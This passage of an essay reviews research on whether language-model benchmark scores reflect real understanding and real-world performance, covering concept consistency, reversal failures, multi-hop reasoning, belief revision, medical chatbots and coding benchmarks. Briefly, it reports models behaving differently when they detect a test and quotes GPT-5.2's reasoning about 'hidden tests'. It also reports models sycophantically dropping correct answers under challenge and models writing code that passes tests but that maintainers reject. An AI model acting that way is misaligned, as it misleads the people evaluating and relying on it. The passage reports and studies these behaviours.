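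In another part of the study, the models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People generally did better than the models on questions about the models' text. But the researchers did not test people on their own writing and assumed they would answer almost perfectly. The first part of the study is therefore the stronger evidence, although it concerns models from 2023.

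### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a wrong but stable idea of it, like the pupil who always counts 5-8-5, or it might have no stable idea at all. To test which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether each one was an example. They measured how often the model's answers disagreed with its original labels and doubled that rate, again so that 1 would mean no better than guessing.

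GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence, meaning its answers contradicted each other about 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored only 0.04 and 0.03, or about 2% contradiction. Reasoning probably helps, since DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, scored 0.13. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0, which was not a reasoning model, scored 0.09.

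The result for GPT-4o also raises a problem for the formal argument, in which each model has one interpretation, a function that always returns the same verdict on the same text. A model that writes a poem as a haiku and then labels it as not a haiku has no single interpretation to compare with the human ones. It would be more accurate to give the probability that the model accepts each text in each kind of task.

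A model can be consistent and still use a concept incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples, but it got 52% of the editing tasks wrong. A second automatic test gave almost the opposite results from the first. Each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, wrote subtly wrong answers as well, and then graded both. On average, 31% of the grades did not match the intended ones, which the researchers describe as a lower bound on misunderstanding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two least coherent models on the first test, did best on this one, with 18%, while o3-mini had 33%. If both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts, they should roughly agree. The second test probably also measures proofreading, since a model can understand what a second cousin is and still miss a small error planted in a paragraph about second cousins.

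*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) repeated this kind of test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 when it had to recognise its own valid examples. It scored 0.13, statistically no better than chance, when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct and then answer the new question. So newer models can still apply a concept correctly in one task and fail to in another, even when they write the second task themselves.

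Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated mistakes from a collection that doctors had checked. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for their scores on medical questions. However, the comparison covers only ten models, and within any one model, greater consistency on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it. Some models may also tend to approve whatever they are shown, which would make them both more consistent and more likely to accept errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from a stable grasp of concepts, but in either case consistency is a poor substitute for checking whether a model's answers are right.

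### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers can also ask what rule a model used to reach one answer, rather than compare several uses of a concept. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that use the same coloured-grid format as ARC but are simpler. Each puzzle focuses on a basic idea such as "inside" or "above". The solver has to produce the final grid and state the rule in words.

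One puzzle shows a few coloured objects, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. The models received each grid as a table of numbers standing for colours. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which did not fit all the examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This fit the examples, but only by coincidence, because the order of the colour numbers was arbitrary.

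With text input and programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people solved from pictures. An accuracy score gives full credit for every correct grid, but about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or unintended. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

These figures may overstate the difference between people and o3. For about 19% of people's correct grids, the researchers could not classify the rule because it was unclear or missing. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the real difference could be well below 20 points. People also saw colours instead of numbers, so they could not sort objects by colour code. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts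 if they worked from numbers. They reply that others had treated high scores on these same number tables as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the stated rules show this inference is unsafe.

It also matters whether the models used the rules they stated. Over 90% of the grids the researchers checked matched the stated rule, which suggests that the models used it but does not prove it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers also fitted its answer, but circuit tracing showed that it had used a different method. The stated rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rules fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles.

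When the models received pictures instead of numbers, the pattern reversed. Gemini produced the right grid for 5.8% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. For o3 the figures were 29.2% and 40.0%, and for Claude 6.9% and 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which kept them from drawing the right result even when they could describe what should happen to the objects. Someone who looked only at accuracy would overestimate the models' grasp of the ideas with text and underestimate it with pictures.

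### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, combined the two approaches. They took the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and gave five newer models the usual task of producing the final grid. They also asked for five other uses of the same rule, each in a new conversation:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule on any grid of that kind.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new before-and-after pairs follows the rule, with no mistakes.
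- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it.
- **Inversion:** given an "after" grid, find a "before" grid that would produce it.

Programs that apply each puzzle's intended rule checked the answers. This removes most of the judgement involved in grading haiku or Reddit posts. However, a puzzle's examples sometimes fit more than one rule, and the programs accept only answers that follow the intended one. The table also gives results for 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

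| Model | Usual task | All five uses | All five, if independent | All five, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 2% |

The three proprietary models scored 84% to 89% on the usual task, but the five models passed all five uses on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Much of this drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model that succeeds at each use 88% of the time, with independent errors, will succeed at all five only $0.88^5$ of the time, or about 53%. Its score would drop 35 points even though it was equally good at every use. The same effect lowers the scores in Gao and colleagues' results, which count a quiz question as solved only if a model also got it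 right with the options in three other orders. One model fell from 74% to 46%, and with independent errors it would have fallen to about 31%.

The fourth column of the table multiplies each model's five separate scores, which gives the share of puzzles it would pass in all five uses if its errors were independent. Every model did better than this, because a puzzle that is easy in one use tends to be easy in the others. If Gemini's failures had all fallen on the same puzzles, it would have passed all five uses on 75.9% of the puzzles, its score on the hardest use. Its actual 58.2% is about halfway between that and the 40% expected from independent errors. So the drop from 89% does not by itself show that the models were inconsistent.

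Beger and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 failed because the uses differed or only because more attempts give more chances to fail. They retested it on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five uses. Trying each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, while trying a single use five times did so 20.2% of the time. Both methods involve five attempts, so the extra 5.3 percentage points should come from the variety of uses. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it almost disappears without the generation task (15.0% against 14.4%). Most of the failures would therefore have shown up if the researchers had only repeated a single use.

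They also compared each model's program with its other answers. Programs that had passed the puzzle's own examples agreed with 99.1% of the right answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones. The low agreement is almost guaranteed, because a correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, though Beger and colleagues take it as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The rate of wrong answers is more informative. From the study's counts, models that had written a correct program still misjudged about 7% of the pairs they classified, and got about 10% of the inversions and 16% of the newly generated pairs wrong.

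These errors may come from failing to find the rule again rather than from failing to use a known rule. Each use was in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see the program it had written and had to work out the rule again from the examples. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 puzzles in both runs. We should consider whether the model is unreliable before concluding that it never understood the rules, as we would with a student who solved a problem one day and got stuck on it the next.

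The scores of 1% to 8% on the new puzzles also need careful interpretation. The models did worse on the usual task there too, scoring 17% to 64%, so the new puzzles were harder for them overall. Each puzzle was solved by at least one colleague who had not designed it, but nobody tested people on the five uses. Most people could not write the program, so a fair comparison would have to let them explain the rule in words.

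The broader test does show differences that the usual score misses. Kimi K2.5 was the weakest model on the usual task, but it passed all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude. This matters when choosing a model to check and repair other people's work. Scores also depend on how long the models reason. Claude's all-five score fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when it had no allowance for reasoning, and the researchers generally ran the other models at low reasoning effort to save money.

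### A comparison with people and newer models

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and none gave people the full set of tasks. Repeating the 32-concept experiment with these models and with people would do much to settle the question. The people should be ones who have already studied the concepts, as the models in effect have. For each concept, the researchers would keep only the people and models that defined it correctly, and graders would mark their other answers without knowing which came from people.

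Suppose people who could define a concept misclassified 5% of the examples, and the newest models that could define it misclassified 25%. A correct definition would then be good evidence of understanding in a person and poor evidence in a model, as Mancoridis and colleagues claim. If people also misclassified 25%, definitions would be a weak test for everyone, and the models' failures would no longer look inhuman. If both groups misclassified about 5%, the gap would have closed for those concepts, and we could reasonably treat a model's correct definition much as we treat a person's.

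Error rates alone would not show whether people and models misunderstand a concept in the same ways, so each participant should classify perhaps 50 examples of it to reveal patterns in their errors. A person who thinks haiku have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make errors that fit that belief. If a model's errors fitted none of the people's beliefs, an exam designed to catch human mistakes could miss those errors, even if the model made no more of them than the people did.

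The puzzles need one further test, in which researchers give a model the correct program it wrote earlier and ask it to use that program to classify, generate and invert pairs. If its errors nearly disappeared, its earlier errors came from having to find the rule again each time. If they remained, the model would be unable to use the rule even when given it, which is much closer to what "potemkin" suggests.

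## Whether models combine and act on the facts they hold

A model may also hold a fact and fail to use it when it matters. Suppose the system that runs the vaccine store has read in a delivery note that batch 12 is measles vaccine, and in a manual that measles vaccine spoils above 8°C. On a warm afternoon, it has to retrieve what the batch contains, combine the two documents, revise its belief that the stock is sound, and hold back the delivery. Integrated use of information requires all four steps. Researchers have mostly tested them separately, so their results show which steps can fail but not how often a model completes all four.

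### Retrieving a fact from either end

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often could not do this. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Afterwards it gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. The gap was smaller for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given those parents, could name the child only 33% of the time. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

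The likely cause is the way models learn. Training on a sentence that puts the title before the composer rewards a model for predicting the composer from the title, but not the title from the composer. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified network that training in one direction stores nothing that could answer the reversed question. People have a milder version of the problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that a reversed question is a fair test only if its answer follows from the original fact. A model that has learned only that Anna is a doctor can't fairly be asked who "the doctor" is, because there could be other doctors.

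Later methods train models on facts in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but the names intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. On invented celebrities, ordinary training left accuracy on reversed questions near zero, while two versions of the hiding method reached 86.4% and 45.0%. But accuracy fell back to 0% if the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse also remained far apart. The models seem to have stored the two as separate entries, like adding a row to LOOK-UP, although the study's simple probe could have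 missed a more complicated connection.

Current models still have the problem, but much less of it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. Among stored facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when it reversed that order. Written reasoning cut the gap from nine points to two. On multiple-choice questions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Unlike the invented facts about composers, well-known facts often appear on the web in both orders. That may be why these models can recognize the answer in either direction even when they can't produce it.

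### Answers that a model holds but does not give

By the same test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26–34% of them without written reasoning and 11–12% with it. These failure rates are high partly because a fact counted as recalled only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly. The models had more difficulty recalling facts from rarely visited pages than from popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least popular pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had stored.

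Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts inside three smaller models. For each question they collected right and wrong answers and measured knowledge as

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer outranks the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

They calculated $K$ once from the probability that the model would give each answer and again from a probe of its internal state. If the probe's $K$ is higher, the model has what they call hidden knowledge. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave the wrong answer, "BMW", a probability of 76%. The question had two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs ($K=0.375$), while the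 probe did so in all eight ($K=1$).

Over about 1,700 questions, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best outward measure (14% higher for Llama and 57% for Gemma). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

As with any probe, this doesn't show that the network uses the information, and ranking an answer is easier than producing it. The practical benefit was also small. Using the probe to choose among each model's own 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and would have raised it to 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them. Hidden knowledge of this kind is almost the opposite of integrated use, because it doesn't guide the model's answers.

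### Combining facts learned separately

To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Testers often require an immediate answer so the model can't write down 86 first.

A right answer may still come from a shortcut. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might say the United States because that country's name often appeared near hers in its training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Another safeguard is to test models on invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed completely to combine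 two invented facts from separate training documents. When the facts were in the same document, or in the prompt, Llama 3 8B sometimes succeeded.

Newer models do better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-step questions and 18% of three-step questions without written reasoning. Adding the irrelevant numbers 1 to 300 after each question raised these scores to 60% and 34%. GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%, and no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, and there is a small chance that the post's workaround sometimes failed. Claude Opus 4's score of 31% on two-step questions is safer evidence of progress because it doesn't have this problem.

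Missing facts don't explain all the failures. *Omanic* (2026) found that even when models answered every single-step question correctly, they got only about 60% of the combined questions right if they had to answer directly. Part of the reason may be that a network has a fixed number of layers. It has to compute the number 86 before it can look up element 86, and by then it may have passed the layers that could do the lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that networks often find the intermediate fact but don't use it in later layers, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did use Texas as the intermediate step between Dallas and its state capital, Austin. The ability to combine facts also develops later than the ability to recall them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models answered one-step questions about birth years almost perfectly, but only the largest, with 8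 billion parameters, reached about 50% on two-step questions, where guessing gives 33%.

In one task from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without written reasoning. Across the study's five tasks, training on the examples sometimes worked even when putting them in the prompt did not. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to explain later data.

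Training may mainly build the connections that help with the training task, which would explain both the successes and the failures. Once a model treats the unnamed city as Paris, every distance becomes easier to predict. But linking an invented fact in one document to an invented fact in another doesn't help predict either document, just as a model can learn to predict a composer's name from a title without learning to predict the title from the name. This explanation is incomplete, because Gemini and Claude answer odd questions about atomic numbers that they probably weren't trained on. Training on enough varied text may teach models a general ability to use one fact to look up another.

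### Revising a belief when the evidence disagrees

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and kept stating how probable the hypothesis was. The researchers measured each change from an old probability $p_0$ to a new one $p_1$ as

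$$w=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction but too far. For example, a model that goes from 50% to 80% in response to a result has multiplied the odds by four. If such results only double the odds, the estimate should have risen to 67%.

Their probabilities were also no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. This is partly because the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true and usually did not tell the models. Telling them to start from 50% made the probabilities somewhat more realistic but made the models worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones. The evidence that the models overreact is stronger, because it accounts for each model's starting probability. A much smaller model did better than both after training on forecasts of this kind, so the results contained usable information.

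Models also seem to abandon what they know too quickly when they gather the data themselves. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the models' beliefs changed most when they first saw data, which rules out that they were relying too heavily on their training. None of the set-ups matched the best statistical method, and giving the models background knowledge did not reliably help.

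Other studies find the opposite fault, that models revise their beliefs too little. *DERELAB* (2026) reports that models handled new information better when it agreed with their prior beliefs than when it conflicted. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), a research agent proposed hypotheses and collected evidence, but did not explicitly revise its beliefs until the researchers gave it a procedure for that. Even then, it never reversed its view of a hypothesis it had initially rated above 70%. Some of those high ratings may have been correct, so this is weaker evidence than the *DERELAB* result.

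The studies used different models and tasks, so both faults may be real. A model may give too much weight to a fresh measurement because it looks like data, and too little to a plain statement that contradicts common sense. It may also change its answer for no good reason. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) cites findings that models often give up a correct answer after a brief challenge from the user. Counting changed answers therefore can't measure revision unless some challenges are right and others are wrong. To reduce these reversals, the paper has the agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply.

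### Knowing the best move and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested action with a bandit task, named after slot machines. A player faces 5, 10 or 20 buttons that pay random amounts around different averages, and has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. Pressing the best button so far is tempting, but a better one may be waiting. A well-known solution is to press the button with the highest value of

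$$\bar r+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the button's average payout, $n$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. After 20 presses, a button that has averaged 0.5 over ten presses scores 1.27, and one that has averaged 0.3 over two presses scores 2.03, so the less familiar button deserves another try. Untried buttons come before both.

The researchers told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out a method of this kind, do the calculations and act on the results. The model's reasoning led to the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only 21% of the time, while 58% of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

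This gap between what the model calculates and what it does appears mostly when it has to try something new. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, its results came close to the standard method's. It could act on payouts it had seen, but it undervalued learning about the others. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the larger Gemma models lost less than the standard method, which isn't always best in such a short game. But Gemma had been told to follow the method, so not acting on its own correct calculation was still a failure.

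Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions by rewarding them for payouts, and both improved. With ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 points. In another test, when there had been few repetitions, it repeated the most frequent earlier choice 35% of the time, down from 70%. Adding a reward for trying new buttons helped further. When trained without written reasoning, the 2B model barely matched the level it had reached with reasoning and no training. The researchers measured the 87% figure on the 27B model, which they did not train, so the evidence that training closes this gap is indirect.

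Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it had to fetch a key and open a door. In three cases selected by the researchers, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into the wall anyway. The researchers also used probes to estimate the position the model represented internally, inferred from its choices which squares it valued, and calculated how much value each move gave up. Written reasoning cut this loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the model's position became harder to decode. But the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of choices not used to infer them before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better estimates of what the model valued.

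### Whether written reasoning is integration or a workaround

Once a model has written a fact down, the fact is part of its input, where even 2023 models could reverse it. The model can also use all its layers again for the next step. This helps explain why written reasoning narrows so many of the gaps, though it doesn't fully close them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that even leading reasoning models did not fully solve tasks that depend on a structure they have to learn from the prompt. Reasoning can also introduce errors. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) showed that when a model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

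In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash invented facts, such as that one category belongs to a larger one and that the larger one has some property. They then trained it to reason about what it had learned. It became about as good at combining these facts as a model with all the documents containing them in its prompt. The skill carried over to a separate set of facts that it had never practised reasoning about, so it had not just memorised more answers.

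Pure reversals, in which the model had learned to go from a name to a description but had to go from the description to the name, remained hard. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled many people, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and a mystery writer, and checked each description until one fitted. This sometimes worked with 120 names, but the model was much less accurate than when the facts were in its prompt, because it sometimes failed to produce the right name or recalled a description incorrectly.

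Requiring integration to mean storing each fact once, in a form that serves every purpose, seems too strict. By that definition, searching like this is a workaround, but people do it too. Many people recite part of the alphabet to work out which letter comes before Q, and we still say they know the alphabet. If new information reliably reaches the answers and actions it should affect, it matters less whether it gets there directly or through a page of text.

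Reliability is the harder requirement, because a system has to search its stored facts without a reminder. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not reason about stored facts as well as they can by default, though further training can improve this. For example, a vaccine system that consults what it knows about measles vaccine only when the manager asks will still release the spoiled batch if the manager doesn't ask.

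Researchers could settle the matter by teaching a model a single correction, stated in one document and in one direction, such as that one maker's vaccine now spoils above 5°C. They would then set tasks that depend on the correction without mentioning it, including some that involve deliveries, alongside tasks that the correction shouldn't affect. They would also vary the number of similar facts the model had learned. If the model applied the correction in every relevant task, however many similar facts it had learned, it would be hard to call the result a mere workaround, even if the model needed to write at length first. If it applied the correction only in tasks that hinted at it, or if its accuracy fell steadily as the number of makers grew, the model would be compensating for knowledge it had not integrated.

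The researchers should also change the temperature limit in the model's written reasoning and see whether the delivery decision changes. Okcu and colleagues ran a similar test in the maze. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move tended to follow that reasoning, so in the maze, at least, the written reasoning influenced the model's choice.

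## Whether scores predict results when actions have consequences

In a consequence-dependent task, we judge a system by what happens after it acts. For example, if a model in a maze walks into a wall, we can see the mistake without an answer key. If benchmark scores have predictive validity, systems with high scores should also do well on these tasks.

An exam question about the vaccine store would give the temperature, name the vaccine and ask whether it was still usable. Running the store is harder. The sensor may be faulty, so the system has to decide whether to ask for a second reading, and a driver may not see the message cancelling a delivery. An exam score can be corrected if a question proves ambiguous, but that would not help children who had received an ineffective vaccine. A system that gets each decision right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of making 100 decisions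 without a mistake. If it also notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its chance of leaving none uncorrected is about 90%, so checking one's own work matters much more in a job than in most exams.

Hardly any existing test has all of these features, partly because researchers can't risk letting an unproven system ruin real vaccines. Instead, they use invented patients or ask experts whether they would accept the model's work. A poor result may mean that the model doesn't understand the subject, but the model may also have had bad tools or incomplete information from its users, or the task may depend on something other than understanding, such as a designer's taste.

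### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues; preprint April 2025, Nature Medicine February 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

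The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant responded to one or two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

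| Model | Names a relevant condition, alone | Mentions one when talking to a user | Picks the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using any of the three chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, for example, about 47% of the control group's would.

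On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation. Then at least half of the people who had seen a relevant condition left it out of their answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Some models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

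The first loss seems to be at least partly the models' fault, because a doctor's job includes finding out what the patient hasn't mentioned. A doctor who knows that a sudden headache is more dangerous than a gradual one will ask how it started. The models had the medical knowledge, since they named the right conditions when they saw every detail, but they didn't reliably use it to decide what to ask, which looks like a failure of integrated use.

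The second loss is harder to interpret. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random. Clearer answers might have helped, but the participants were also playing a role for £2.25 and had no symptoms of their own to worry about. A fifth group that typed its questions to a human doctor would have shown how much is lost when similar participants consult a competent adviser.

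Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the wrong action 44% of the time on average, so users' behavior can't explain the results in the last column of the table. Identifying what might be wrong with someone and judging how urgently they need help seem to be different abilities, at least in these models.

Bean and colleagues also compared these results with the models' scores on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the benchmark of medical exam questions that other researchers altered to test pattern-matching. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with their help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. The study had only 30 combinations of model and scenario, too few to rule out a weak relationship, but it does show that people can do poorly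 with help from a model that passes the exam.

Language models acting as patients didn't accurately predict how the human participants would do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did best on different scenarios. Developers who test a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how well it works with people.

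Doctors also have trouble using the models' advice. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Thellmann and colleagues cite work by Alaa and colleagues (2025) as further evidence that high benchmark scores don't predict real-world performance. One likely reason is that an exam question contains the facts a candidate needs and few others, while a patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, repeat old errors and lack a relevant test result because nobody ordered the test.

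The models in the user study date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether real users will get better results. Newer models may be better at asking about what a patient leaves out. Tests with simulated patients can't settle this, because a frightened person may not answer the questions they are asked, as a simulated patient does. Repeating the study with current models would be more informative than any further exam result.

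### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified seemed closer to real work than a medical exam because its problems came from real bug reports and the repaired program had to run. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. There was evidence that models had seen some of the answers, and OpenAI's audit of 138 difficult problems found that the tests could reject working repairs. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One test required a function with a particular name, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would get no credit. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

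GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. They make up about 6% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by roughly that much in the previous six months. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, though it doesn't claim that leaked answers explain all 31 solutions. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one of the problems included the words "hidden tests will check new behavior".

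Some of these faults are inherent in using real projects. OpenAI explained after auditing another coding benchmark that programmers write tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. They have no reason to make the tests fair to someone who solves the problem differently.

Tests can also be too lenient. A software project's maintainers decide which proposed changes become part of the program. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which high-scoring models often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept. In one experiment, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person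 or a model had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The acceptance rate for the models' changes was on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores, and METR found weak evidence that it was improving more slowly than the scores.

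Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else, so the tests had missed a real failure. Others worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which is weak evidence about whether the model understood the bug. Models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. METR therefore didn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

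FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a model's code. Maintainers spend more than 40 hours preparing each task. They write a list of criteria and mark some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the remaining points. One check runs the tests the model wrote on the old, faulty program, where they should fail if they test for the bug. Another checks that the model hasn't altered unrelated files.

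One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the screen's error channel. The user would see the same text either way. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen. This code would pass an ordinary test because the fault has no consequences until somebody changes the program.

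Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and added more criteria that a model has to infer. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should fix both. Every model scored lower on the new version, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
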